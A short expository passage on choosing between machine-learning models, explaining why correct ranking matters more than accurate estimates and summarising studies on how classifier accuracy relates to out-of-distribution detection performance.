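Choosing between models only requires accuracy estimates that rank them correctly. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 82% and 80%. Estimates of 80.5% and 81.5% are each off by only 1.5 points, but they rank the worse model higher. The ranking would be correct with estimates of 72% and 70%, even though each is off by ten points.

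The most accurate model may not be the best choice if it must also support OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. OOD AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network (rank correlation 0.38), and to fall slightly above that level (−0.08). *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) found that, for fetal ultrasound images, the classifier that performed the main task was not always the best basis for detecting OOD images. When the two differ, developers could use the main classifier for its labels and a second one only to detect OOD images.
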